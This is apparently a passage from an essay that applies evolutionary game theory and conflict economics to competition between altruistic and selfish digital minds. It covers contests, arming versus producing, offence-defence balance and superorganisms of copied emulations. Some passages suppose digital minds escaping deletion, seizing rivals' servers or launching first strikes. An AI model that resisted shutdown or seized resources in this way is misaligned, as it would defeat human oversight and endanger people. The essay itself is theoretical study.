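| Selfish | Selfish | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Two altruists do better than two selfish agents because they waste less on fighting each other. But against either type of rival, a selfish agent earns more than an altruist would. So if agents meet at random in a large population, selfish agents can invade a population of altruists, but altruists can't invade a selfish one.

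This happens even though the agents can see each other's motives, as in Bester and Güth's game. In a contest, a selfish agent's best reply to a rival's effort x is √x − x. This curve is flat at x = 0.25, the effort two selfish agents settle on, so an agent that competes slightly less hard doesn't get its rival to ease off. Leininger (2008) proves in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* that selfishness is the only stable weight between −1 and 1 when the population is infinite. Spite is also a disadvantage, because against a selfish rival, a mind with a weight of −0.5 earns 0.24, more than the altruist's 0.222 but less than the 0.25 a selfish mind earns.

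Only concern for the rival weakens an agent in this model. A mind that wants the servers in order to run a famine-relief programme, but gives zero weight to its rival's payoff, fights as hard as an egoist. Its giving slows its growth only after the contest, as in the base case.

### How much assortment altruists need

Now let the assortment be r instead of zero. A rare altruist then meets another altruist with probability r, and its type can enter a selfish population if

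0.375r + 0.222(1 − r) > 0.25,

which holds when r is above 2/11, or about 0.18. Once altruists are common, a rare selfish agent meets its own type with probability r and an altruist otherwise. The altruists can keep it out if

0.25r + 0.444(1 − r) < 0.375,

which requires r to be above 5/14, or about 0.36. Between these two values neither type can eliminate the other. At r = 0.25, for example, the population settles with altruists making up one third.

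The giving game had a single threshold, c/b. This contest has two because a selfish agent gains 0.194 from meeting an altruist instead of another selfish agent, while an altruist gains only 0.153 from the same change. Selfish agents therefore gain more than altruists do as altruists become common.

Both thresholds apply to a contest between weights of exactly one half and zero. If mutants can have any weight, we need to ask which weight no slightly different mutant can beat. Take a mutant whose weight is lower than everyone else's by a small amount δ. When it meets its own kind, both spend more, and each loses δ/4. When it meets a resident with weight α, it gains about (δ/4) · α/(1 − α). Gains and losses balance when

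r = (1 − r) · α/(1 − α), so α = r.

Selection again favours a weight equal to the assortment. At r = 0.4, complete egoists cannot displace a population with a weight of 0.5, but agents that care slightly less can, and this can repeat until the weight falls to 0.4.

### A rival that fights more cheaply

Now suppose the selfish rival is more capable, meaning each unit of effort costs it half as much. In the formula for p, we divide each agent's term (1 − α or 1 − β) by that agent's cost per unit of effort. The payoff formula stays the same.

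The altruist's chance of winning drops to 0.2 and its payoff to 0.12, while the rival earns 0.64. A selfish agent of the same ordinary ability would win a third of the time against this rival and earn 0.111, leaving the rival 0.444. The altruist earns slightly more because it spends 0.08 instead of 0.222, and the stronger rival, facing little resistance, also spends less. But the rival gains far more from this than the altruist does.

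Greater ability, which makes effort easier, helps much less once everybody has it. Two capable egoists respond to each other's extra effort with more of their own and still keep only 0.25 each, while two ordinary altruists keep 0.375 each. Less able altruists can therefore enter a population of capable egoists if r is above about 0.51, and can also keep such egoists out of their own population if r is above about 0.68. Less able egoists can do neither unless agents meet only their own type. Altruism can thus make up for lower ability in a contest, but only with a good deal of assortment.

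Altruists can also have the advantage. An altruist with a weight of one half that needs half the resources for the same effort wins half its contests against ordinary egoists and earns 0.375, while they earn 0.25. It can spread even if agents meet at random. But a selfish agent with the same ability would earn 0.444, so the altruist is safe only until an egoist acquires that ability.

Milchtaich and Zahojay show that the savings from mutual concern are quite general. They give both contestants the same weight and let their costs differ. As the shared weight rises, both sides spend less and their combined payoff goes up, while shared spite has the opposite effect. But when two firms choose how much to produce for the same market, a little mutual altruism can leave both poorer. Milchtaich and Zahojay treat the weight as fixed and don't ask whether it would survive selection, and the table above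 shows why it might not.

### Why small populations favour spite

A mind with a weight of −1 cares as much about its rival's losses as about its own gains. Against a selfish rival, it spends 0.444 and earns 0.222, while the rival earns 0.111. If it were selfish too, each would earn 0.25. If these two are the only minds, the spiteful one grows twice as fast as the other. In a population of a million, it hurts only one competitor, and almost all the others still earn 0.25 and outgrow it.

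Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adapted the evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations. He found that agents playing a stable strategy act partly to lower their competitors' payoffs, and do so more strongly in smaller populations.

The amount of spite that selection favours depends on the size of the population. In a population of N agents who meet in pairs, a lone mutant has N − 1 competitors. Its behaviour affects only the one it meets, so the competitors' average payoff changes by 1/(N − 1) of what that rival gains or loses. To get ahead of this average, the mutant should maximise its own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) times its rival's. Leininger proves that the stable weight on a rival's payoff is −1/(N − 1).

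This is another case of α = r. No agent can meet itself, so an agent in a small population meets its own type slightly less often than agents of the other type do. If k of the N agents are altruists, an altruist's chance of meeting another altruist is (k − 1)/(N − 1), while a selfish agent's chance of meeting an altruist is k/(N − 1). The assortment is the difference between these chances, −1/(N − 1).

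| Population | Stable weight | Each agent spends | Each agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.313 | 0.188 |
| 11 | −0.10 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| 101 | −0.01 | 0.253 | 0.248 |

Two agents spend the whole prize on fighting, and so do larger populations if everyone competes for one prize at once. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) lets selection act directly on how much agents spend. In the Nash equilibrium among n selfish agents, each spends (n − 1)d/n² of the prize, where d is the contest's decisiveness. The evolutionarily stable amount is higher, d/n. Together the agents then spend a fraction d of the prize, however many take part, so none of it is left when d = 1.

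Suppose five minds compete for a prize of 100 with d = 1. In the Nash equilibrium, each spends 16. Under selection, each ends up spending 20 and winning 20 on average, for a net gain of zero. If one mind cuts its spending back to 16, its average net gain rises to 0.67, but it falls behind the others because its restraint improves their chances of winning and raises their average net gain to 0.83 each.

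At higher levels of decisiveness, the model implies that agents together spend more than the prize is worth. With d = 1.2, the five minds would spend a total of 120 to win 100. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, argues that this comparison leaves out the losers' losses, because in nature a winner gains at the losers' expense. If the other four have to supply the winner's 100, each contestant stands to win 100 or lose 25, a difference of 125, and stable total spending never exceeds that. This reasoning applies to digital minds fighting over servers that a rival already runs on, but not over newly built servers that nobody owns yet.

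Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, questions the explanation for this result because it seems to require agents to imitate behaviour that loses money on average, when a rational agent would stay out. This objection is weaker for software, because a type can spread when its owners copy it, without anyone choosing to imitate it. But a type that loses resources in every contest needs income from elsewhere to pay for those copies. The rules of the contest also affect spending. Shunda (2010), in *Evolutionarily Stable Behavior in Winner-Pay Contests*, finds that if only the winner pays its bid, selection still pushes spending above the Nash level but never above the value of the prize. An auction for hardware would therefore be less wasteful than a lobbying battle over it.

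### Altruists and envious agents living off each other

Konrad (2002), in *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, studied the most decisive kind of contest, in which the higher spender always wins. His agents meet at random in a large population and can't see each other's motives. Some are altruists, who enjoy a rival's win α times as much as their own. The others are envious and suffer from a rival's win with weight β.

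In equilibrium both types randomise. Altruists always spend less than envious agents, so they lose every contest against one, but cheaply. They win half their contests against each other, also cheaply. Envious agents beat every altruist and then throw the gains away when they meet their own kind. Each type therefore does better when it is rare, and the population settles where the share of altruists is

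β / (α + β).

If both weights are one half, each type makes up half the population, and every agent earns an eighth of the prize on average. Selfish agents in the same contest would compete away the entire prize and earn nothing. Stronger envy raises the share of altruists, because envious agents then do more damage to each other, while stronger altruism lowers it.

The balance lasts only if there are no selfish agents. Konrad notes that a purely selfish type can invade any such mixture and ends up as the only type left. In the example, a selfish newcomer can spend slightly more than any altruist would and earn a quarter of the prize, twice what the residents get. As its type takes over, that advantage disappears and everyone's payoff falls to zero. Since a developer could presumably build a selfish mind at least as easily as a spiteful one, this kind of coexistence seems unlikely to protect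 altruists among digital minds.

### When a sign of ownership prevents the fight

Animals also compete for fixed prizes, such as territory and mates. The basic model in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) is a game between "hawks" and "doves". A hawk escalates until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Winning the prize adds V to a player's payoff, and an injury subtracts D.

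| | Opponent escalates | Opponent displays |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | (V − D)/2 | V |
| Display | 0 | V/2 |

If the value of the prize (V) exceeds the harm from an injury (D), everyone escalates. Otherwise, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability V/D. When V is 40 and D is 100, agents escalate 40% of the time and earn 12 on average, although they would earn 20 if they all displayed. Doves, the agents that display, hold back because they might get hurt, not because they are altruists.

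The outcome changes if the contestants differ in some way that both can see. If one of them found the resource first, for example, the strategy "escalate if you were first, retreat if you came second" is stable when V is less than D. Agents who all follow it never fight, so the average payoff rises to 20. This holds even if being first doesn't make an agent stronger or the resource more valuable to it. The opposite rule, under which owners give way to newcomers, is stable for the same reason.

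Maynard Smith and Parker describe Gilbert's experiment on swallowtail butterflies in California. Males occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and a male that arrives at an occupied hilltop normally leaves after a brief challenge. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark on the days between. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought a long and damaging battle, apparently because each had come to treat the hilltop as its own.

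This kind of rule removes the disadvantage altruists have in contests. Like a selfish agent, an altruist whose weight lies between zero and one prefers to keep what it owns when its rival will retreat and to give way when the owner would fight. The two earn equal payoffs, so selection favors neither. The altruists need only a clear record of who owns what, not assortment or visible motives.

But the rule protects whoever already has the resource. Maynard Smith and Parker assume that an agent's strategy doesn't affect how often the agent is the owner. If selfish minds acquired most of the hardware before the rule took hold, the rule would preserve their lead.

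Strength can also settle contests. Suppose the stronger contestant wins a fight with probability s. It is stable for the weaker one to give way if D/V, the harm from an injury divided by the value of the prize, is greater than (1 − s)/s. If the stronger side wins 80% of fights, the harm only has to exceed a quarter of the prize's value. A less capable altruist then loses without a fight, but so does a less capable egoist. If the harm is more than four times the prize's value, it is also stable for the stronger side to give way, although Maynard Smith and Parker think such a rule is unlikely to arise in nature.

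They also discuss when these conventions fail. Both contestants may believe they are the stronger one and escalate. Features that exaggerate strength will spread if opponents can't detect the bluff, although selection also favours opponents who can. This suggests that ownership would be a better basis than strength for settling contests between digital minds, since a public register could record who holds which server, while the abilities of a rival's software may be hard to judge from outside. Animals should fight more when the prize is large compared with the cost of injury, for example when the loser of a territory has little chance of finding another. A mind that will stop running unless it gets more hardware is in a similar position, so it has little reason to respect a register.

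### A few large rivals or many small ones

The size of this effect depends on the number of competitors in the whole population, rather than the number in any one contest. In the model by Hehenkamp and colleagues, evolutionarily stable spending is N/(N − 1) times the Nash level, where N is the population size. When five minds compete for a prize, selection raises their spending by a quarter if they are the whole population, but by only about one part in a million if they are drawn from a population of a million.

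Spite is negligible among many small rivals, where the fate of altruists depends on assortment, relative ability and respect for ownership. Among a few large rivals, selection favours agents that want the others to lose, which can also undermine respect for ownership. Under Schaffer's criterion, an agent in the hawk-dove game that fights for what others own can get ahead whenever V/D is greater than (N − 2)/N. In a large population, ownership is safe if the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the prize. Among five rivals, the harm has to be more than 1.67 times that value, and among three, more than three times. Between two rivals, no injury is severe enough to protect ownership, because a latecomer that gives way always falls behind the owner, while one that fights does as well as its opponent on average.

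*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions of resources that they would accept in a Nash equilibrium, and fight instead.

Rivals are harder to count when minds can be copied, because a million copies that share their winnings and never compete with each other act as a single contestant. If a few dozen uploads filled almost every job, as Hanson thinks possible, and each family of copies acted as one, there would be only a few dozen contestants. Spite would still be weak in pairwise contests, where the stable weight with 30 families is about −0.03. Strong spite requires that there be only a handful of rivals, and luck could easily outweigh it among so few.

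## Defensive spending and the choice between producing and arming

In the contests above, nobody could add to the prize. Digital minds would also produce things, such as software, research or energy, which rivals might seize. Each mind would then have to divide its resources between production and arms. "Arms" here means anything that helps a mind take or keep output, including weapons, guards, hacking tools and security audits.

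According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Economics of Conflict* (2007), Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and arming in 1954, but his work had no noticeable effect on economics until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led a revival of the subject decades later. In the simplest of these models, an altruist can give away most of its income every period without losing ground to a selfish rival.

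### The paradox of power

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones, rather than losing more ground to them, because they have more reason to fight.

In his model, two minds start with resources R₁ and R₂, which add up to R. Mind 1 spends G₁ on arms, mind 2 spends G₂, and both put the rest into production. As Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, an implementation of the model in code, points out, all output falls into a common pool that either side can capture. In the simplest version, each unit put into production yields one unit of output. The minds choose their arms at the same time, and Tullock's formula, with arms in place of spending, gives each side's share of the pool. With decisiveness d, mind 1's income is

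[G₁ᵈ / (G₁ᵈ + G₂ᵈ)] × (R − G₁ − G₂).

Let d be 1. One more unit of arms increases mind 1's share of the pool by G₂/(G₁ + G₂)², but it also removes a unit of output, of which mind 1 would have received its share. Mind 1 stops arming when the gain equals the loss:

G₂(R − G₁ − G₂) / (G₁ + G₂)² = G₁ / (G₁ + G₂).

Mind 2's condition is the same with G₁ and G₂ exchanged. Both conditions hold only if

G₁ = G₂ = R/4.

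Each side therefore spends a quarter of the combined resources on arms, regardless of which side owns more. The remaining half goes into production, and each side takes half the output. The poorer side can only do this if it owns at least a quarter of the combined resources or, equivalently, at least a third as much as the richer side.

Suppose an altruist has 1 unit of resources and a selfish rival has 2. Each puts 0.75 into arms. The altruist then produces 0.25 and the rival 1.25, and each ends up with 0.75. Both are worse off than if property were secure, when they would keep 1 and 2. The rival loses much more because it supplies most of the output they fight over.

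Hirshleifer called this equalisation the strong form of the paradox. In the weak form, the gap between the two sides narrows without closing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that the strong form requires agents that don't mind risk and whose work doesn't make each other's work more productive. If either condition fails, the richer side arms more and wins more often. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox.

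An altruist that refuses to arm loses everything in this model. The rival needs only a trace of arms to take the whole pool, so it ends up with almost all 3 units. This severity comes from a formula in which only the ratio of the two sides' arms matters. In Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the alternative is a formula that depends on the difference between them. The altruist's share might then be

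1 / (1 + e^(G₂ − G₁)),

where G₁ is the altruist's arms. With the same starting resources, both sides would arm with 0.5 and receive 1. If the altruist didn't arm at all, the rival would arm with 0.44 and receive 1.56, but the altruist would still receive 1. So pacifism is fatal only if a small armed force can take everything from an undefended owner. That may be true of an unprotected server, which an intruder can copy or wipe in full.

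### Giving while defending

Now suppose the altruist gives away part of its income each period and starts the next period with the rest, while the rival keeps all of its income. Suppose also that each unit put into production yields 8/3 units of output, which leaves the incentive to arm unchanged.

When the altruist starts with 1 unit and the other mind with 2, they again put a total of 1.5 units into production. This yields 4 units of output, and each mind receives 2. The altruist gives away 1, so the next period starts with the same amounts. It can therefore give away half its income indefinitely without falling further behind.

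Unlike in the base case, the altruist's share doesn't shrink, because part of the gifts effectively comes out of the rival's income. If the altruist had kept its whole income, both minds would have started the next period with 2 units and earned 2.67 each, but with the gift both stay at 2.

The altruist can give away as much as two thirds of its income and still recover half the output. The two incomes are equal, so an altruist that gives away a fraction g keeps 1 − g for every unit the rival keeps, and it recovers half the output as long as 1 − g is at least one third. An altruist that gives more puts everything into arms and still takes less than half. It survives even if it gives 80%, but it ends up with a quarter of the output and a sixteenth of the resources at the start of each period.

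This generosity relies on taking what others have made. At the two-thirds limit, the altruist produces nothing and lives entirely off its rival's work, which many altruists would object to. Concern for the rival also weakens an altruist. If the altruist in the 1-against-2 example gives the rival's income a weight of one half, it arms with only a third of a unit, while the rival arms with two thirds. Output rises from 1.5 to 2, but the altruist's income falls from 0.75 to 0.67 and the rival's rises to 1.33. With a weight of one, the altruist cares only about total output, so it doesn't arm and is left with nothing.

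The two-thirds figure is an illustration, not a forecast for digital minds. It depends on assuming that all output is open to seizure, each side considers only this period's income, both sides' arms are equally effective, and neither side can eliminate the other.

### Secure property brings the base case back

The first assumption matters most. Suppose each mind safely keeps part of what it produces, and only a fraction s goes into the contested pool. The same calculation then has each side spending sR/4 on arms. As before, the altruist gives away half its income.

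| Fraction of output open to seizure | Altruist's eventual share of resources |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 0% | 0% |

As property becomes more secure, less of the altruist's giving comes out of the selfish rival's resources. When property is fully secure, the altruist returns to the base case. Insecurity protects the altruist's share by slowing the rival's growth. But growth slows because resources are wasted on arms, so the altruist has less to give than it would in a safer world of the same size.

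A mind can also gain some security by producing less. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each agent can switch to an inferior product that nobody can steal. With two identical agents and a decisiveness of 1, both switch if the safe product is worth more than half as much as the contested one. A digital mind might move from a rich shared market to isolated hardware, where it earns less. Anything it gave away would then come entirely out of its own growth.

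### When a lead in arms counts for more

At a decisiveness of d, both sides arm with

[d / (d + 1)] × R/2,

provided the poorer side has at least d/(d + 2) of the richer side's resources. An altruist that starts level can therefore give up to 2/(d + 2) of its income and still take half the output. The table also shows what happens in a single period when the altruist has 1 unit, the rival has 2, and each unit put into production yields one.

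| Decisiveness | Altruist's arms | Rival's arms | Altruist's income | Rival's income | Most an altruist can give from a level start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 33% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 25% |

Hirshleifer's paradox holds only while decisiveness is below a limit, which is about 4.3 in this example. Above that limit, the rival's income is more than twice the altruist's, so the richer side gains relative to the poorer one.

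Giving does the most harm just below this limit. At a decisiveness of 4, a selfish mind with half its rival's resources catches up within a few periods. A mind in the same position that gives away a third of its income falls further behind every period. Altruists in such a world would do better to give nothing until they had caught up.

Hirshleifer later argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) that this kind of competition can last only if decisiveness is low enough and every contestant earns enough to survive. Otherwise, competition among equals may give way to a hierarchy or to a formless state without stable holdings. The second condition is a problem for minds that pay rent on their hardware. If each mind needs 0.8 units a period to keep running, the altruist and its rival would both run short in the first period at a decisiveness of 1, even though they started with 3 units between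 them.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, disagreed with Hirshleifer, concluding that fighting and production can coexist at high decisiveness, although the balance becomes easier to upset. The results differ because Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor, while Hausken modeled groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others. In the model from *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* (2014), however, one group dies out once decisiveness between groups is high enough. Minds that fully share their goals wouldn't leave the fighting to each other, so Hirshleifer's model may describe them better.

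### A better-armed or more productive rival

In these models, an altruist suffers if a selfish rival is better at fighting, but gains if the rival is only better at producing.

Take fighting first. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, add a factor to the contest formula for one side's military technology or favourable geography. Let each unit of the rival's arms count for four of the altruist's, with decisiveness at 1. If both have enough resources, the altruist takes

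1 / (1 + √4) = 1/3

of the output. In the 1-against-2 example, it puts its whole unit into arms and receives 0.5, while the rival arms with 0.5 and receives 1. The altruist is now exactly at the edge of the range where it can take a third. If it gives away half its income, it drops out of this range and settles at a seventh of the output.

A selfish mind with the same inferior arms would keep taking a third of output. The rival's better arms therefore reduce any opponent's share from a half to a third, and the altruist loses the rest by giving. Against an equally armed rival, the same gifts wouldn't have reduced the altruist's share.

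When minds can produce as well as arm, the more productive side does worse. Suppose both minds have 1 unit of resources, but the rival produces four units of output from each unit of resources and the altruist only one. The rival gives up more output for each unit it puts into arms, so it arms with 0.42 units while the altruist arms with 0.83. The rival produces 2.33 of the 2.5 units of output but receives only 0.83, and the altruist takes the other 1.67. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use this result to explain why kings and warriors lived better than the people who fed them. They also cite Gonzalez (2005), who found that an agent may turn down better technology even when it is free, because its rivals would respond by arming more relative to it.

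This reverses the base case, in which a more productive rival displaced both altruists and egoists. But a selfish rival that can plan better would probably be good at both production and fighting, and it could choose which to improve. Where property is insecure, it has good reason to improve its weapons first.

### Striking first to remove the loser

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides survive every period. If one side can eliminate the other, the winner never has to arm again, so expecting a long future makes war more attractive.

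Garfinkel and Skaperdas show this with two minds that contest a resource in each of two periods. After arming, they either divide it or fight. Fighting destroys part of the resource in both periods, but the winner takes everything that remains and the loser is eliminated. Suppose the resource is worth 100 in each period, decisiveness is 1 and neither side discounts the future. If war destroys 10%, the winner gets 90 in each period. Each side has an even chance of winning, so the expected value of war is 90 for each. Under a peaceful settlement, each gets 50 in each period but has to spend 22.5 on arms in the second, which leaves 77.5, so both prefer to fight.

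If war destroys 40%, it is worth only 60, and peace is worth 85. The two options are equally good when war destroys 20%. In general, both sides prefer war when the fraction that survives exceeds

(1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λd/2),

where λ is the weight they put on the second period. The more they care about the future, the more destruction they will accept. This undoes the result for giving: an altruist that matches its rival's arms still has a one in two chance of losing everything in the first war.

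A settlement lasts only if neither side expects to gain by breaking it. In a paper on territorial disputes, Grossman argues that whether it lasts depends on how much more effective attacking is than defending or counterattacking, and on how quickly fortifications wear out or become obsolete. Software defences could become obsolete as soon as somebody finds a new flaw.

Peace can also help altruists. If war is destructive and the two sides split what they save by avoiding it, a larger arsenal improves each side's bargaining position less, so both arm less. In the 1-against-2 example, suppose a war would destroy half of all output. Each side then arms with 0.5 instead of 0.75 and receives 1. The altruist could give away up to 80% of its income and still get half the output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest that norms against threats could reduce arming in the same way, even without an authority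 to enforce them.

### The balance of offence and defence

Both the danger of a first strike and the cost of preventing one depend on how hard it is to attack compared with defending, which strategists call the offence-defence balance. It is often measured by how much an attacker has to spend to overcome a given amount of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote an example in which an attacker needs 3 million dollars to defeat a defence that cost 1 million, a balance of 3 to 1. They treat the advantage of moving first separately. An expensive attack might still work only if it came as a surprise.

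In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) distinguish fortifications, which only protect property, from offensive weapons, which can be used to seize it. They show that there can be an equilibrium in which nobody buys offensive weapons and all property is secure.

A simplified version shows what such security costs. A mind with 1 unit builds fortifications worth D and produces 1 − D. A rival sees the fortifications and then decides how much to spend on an attack, A. It captures a fraction A/(A + θD) of the output, where θ measures how effective defence is. The first small amount spent on attack returns (1 − D)/(θD) per unit. The rival doesn't attack if this is less than the one unit it could have produced instead, so full protection requires

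D = 1 / (1 + θ).

If defence and attack are equally effective (θ = 1), a mind must devote half of its resources to security. The share falls to a tenth when θ is 9 and to 1% when θ is 99. It doesn't depend on the rival's wealth, so a small altruist can protect itself against a very rich egoist. The share is also the same whatever a mind values, so good defences protect an altruist from robbery but return it to the base case.

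A partial improvement in defence can be worse than none. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few arms are then enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts towards offence, their welfare first falls and then rises. Researchers also disagree about whether war becomes more likely when attacking is easier. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, Robert Jervis thought that easier attack would make states fear each other and strike preventively, while James Fearon suggested that it could make the results of war so unpredictable that cautious leaders would avoid it.

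### Would defence be cheap for digital minds?

One argument for expecting defence to need few resources is that a program has a limited number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled attackers and defenders who both search for vulnerabilities in the same system. When both spend little, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both spend a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, so extra spending by both sides helps the defender.

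For example, suppose a system has 20 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, independently of the other.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a flaw the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect progress in AI to increase the number of vulnerabilities that both attackers and defenders can discover. Their result suggests that software could become much less secure before it becomes much more secure. An altruist would have to survive the less secure period, and giving resources away could make that harder. If the attacker and the altruist both find 99% of flaws, the attacker has an 18% chance of finding a way in. If the altruist can only afford to find 90%, that chance rises to 88%.

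Defenders can make up some of this difference by sharing. Copying a repair takes almost no resources, so a group of altruists could jointly fund one thorough search for flaws and protect all its members, along with anyone else who runs the same software. But a flaw they all miss exposes all of them at once.

Backups and encryption protect an altruist's values better than they protect its share of resources. A mind with copies in many places is hard to destroy, so a rival has less reason to launch a first strike meant to eliminate it. But a backup can't run without hardware, so an attacker that seizes the mind's servers can still reduce it to a stored file. Encryption can keep an attacker from reading a mind's memories or copying its skills, which lowers the value of what it captures, but the attacker can still wipe the disks and use the machines.

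Distance protects hardware more than software. In *Nonparasitic Warlords and Geographic Distance*, Hionis (2015) models distance as a direct obstacle in territorial conflict by placing two warlords at opposite ends of a line with difficult terrain between them. Soldiers or drones have to cross that terrain to reach a data centre, but an intruder on the network doesn't. Attacks at machine speed add to the advantage of moving first if they finish before a slower defender responds. Automated defences can react just as fast, but only if the altruist has the resources to run them at the speed of its rivals' attacks.

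Human history gives reasons to doubt that security will be cheap. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that conflict costs far more than the usual estimates of waste from taxes and trade barriers, and that enforcing property rights is expensive even where property is fairly safe. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite an estimate by Hess (2003) that conflict cost 147 countries an average of 8% of their consumption between 1960 and 1992, including 3.2% for the United States and 65% for Iraq. These figures describe humans, who can't encrypt their possessions or restore themselves from a backup, but they do suggest that the cost of security depends heavily on institutions. Skaperdas and Vaidya credit modern states with reducing that cost through law, checks and balances, and professional bureaucracies.

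A digital mind probably needs the fewest resources to defend its code and the most to defend its hardware and energy, which stay in one place and are useful to any attacker. Hardware and energy also determine how many copies the mind can run.

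## Cooperation among copies of the same mind

A mind that keeps control of its hardware can fill it with copies of itself. These copies start with the same goals, so they may make sacrifices for each other that no stranger would make. Shulman thinks families of self-sacrificing copies would therefore displace minds that each look after themselves. Hanson thinks ordinary contracts would provide most of the same benefits. A mind can give up everything for its copies and still care about nobody else, so the success of such families would not show that altruists can survive.

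### How closely related are copies?

Under Hamilton's rule, a disposition to help spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the recipient's gain, and c is the helper's loss. An upload and a fresh copy of it have an r close to one, so helping should spread among copies whenever they gain more than the helper loses.

But r measures similarity in the particular gene or trait, not overall similarity. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* points out that altruism loses if altruists help non-altruists, even genetically very similar ones. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, give the extreme case of a new mutation in one cell of a body. No other cell carries it, so r is zero for that gene, although the cells are otherwise almost identical. Similarly, an upload could forget French and take up chess without lowering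 its r with the other copies, as long as they all stay disposed to help each other.

Suppose a copy shuts itself down and gives its server to a sister better suited to the current work. The copy could have earned 100 units with the server, and the sister could earn 130. Suppose also that each running copy has a 1% chance per week of losing the disposition to do this. The disposition spreads if 130r is greater than 100, or r is above 0.77. If few minds outside the family have the disposition, r is roughly the chance that the sister still has it.

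| Weeks since the copies separated | r | Highest cost at which the sacrifice spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 130 |
| 26 | 0.77 | 100 |
| 52 | 0.59 | 77 |

So this family has about half a year before selection turns against the sacrifice.

It also matters whom the copies compete with. In *Kin Selection in the RNA World*, which models replicating molecules, the benefit of cooperation depends on whether the extra copies it produces displace nearby relatives or strangers elsewhere. If copies of one upload did all the contract law, a copy that helped another win a server would be taking that server from a third copy.

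Simulated robots behave as Hamilton's rule predicts. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports ten simulations of 500 generations in which each robot worked with its own clone, and ten in which it worked with a random partner. Helping rose to high levels among the clones and stayed very low among the randomly paired robots. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) varied relatedness, costs and benefits in groups of foraging robots and found that altruism depended on all three.

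### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. People work much better at some times than at others because they get tired, distracted and bored, and they do no work while asleep. A superorganism could save its members' states regularly and find the moment of peak productivity. For each short job, it would start a copy from that moment, let it do the work, and delete it to make room for the next fresh copy. For a longer job, one copy could first learn the background, and the group would then save a new state to work from. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so.

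All this requires deleting an enormous number of copies. A self-concerned copy would rather escape than be replaced, while a member of a superorganism would accept deletion willingly. That willingness also makes riskier research possible. The family could alter its members' software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, delete the many copies that were impaired, and keep the few that improved.

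The family can also check a saved state's loyalties before relying on them, by putting copies through psychological tests and staged situations and inspecting their software as they run. If the state passes, every later copy starts with the same loyalties, and a copy that agrees to run only briefly before being deleted has little chance to develop new ones.

Shared loyalties solve a commercial problem. A family that has spent heavily on improving a mind can't recover the money if the improved copies multiply until their wages only cover the rent on their hardware. Patents might prevent this, but labour would be such a large share of business costs that the temptation to pirate minds would be stronger than the temptation to pirate software is today. Members of a superorganism would limit their copying voluntarily, so no court would have to enforce the limit.

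These advantages determine who can afford hardware once competition has driven wages down to the cost of renting it. If a self-concerned upload earns 100 per server and pays 100 in rent, a superorganism that earns 150 from the same server can outbid it. The upload then has to draw on its savings to match the higher rent, and it stops running when they are gone.

Some people may accept deletion because they do not regard it as death. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. However, the survey asked about successors, whereas a copy facing deletion has to identify with a sibling. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier does. Even a mind that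 cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make them care about each other. If A makes B and C and cares equally about both, A's wishes are best served when B and C also care equally about both.

A government could ban such families, but Shulman expects countries that allowed them to grow faster and gain military power. They might also be more willing to go to war. In his example, two powers each have weapons that would destroy the other in a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the aggressor's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would face a 90% chance of death if their side struck first, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it had built new hardware from the spoils. Growing back from a tenth to full size takes about 3.3 doublings, or ten weeks if the economy doubles every three weeks.

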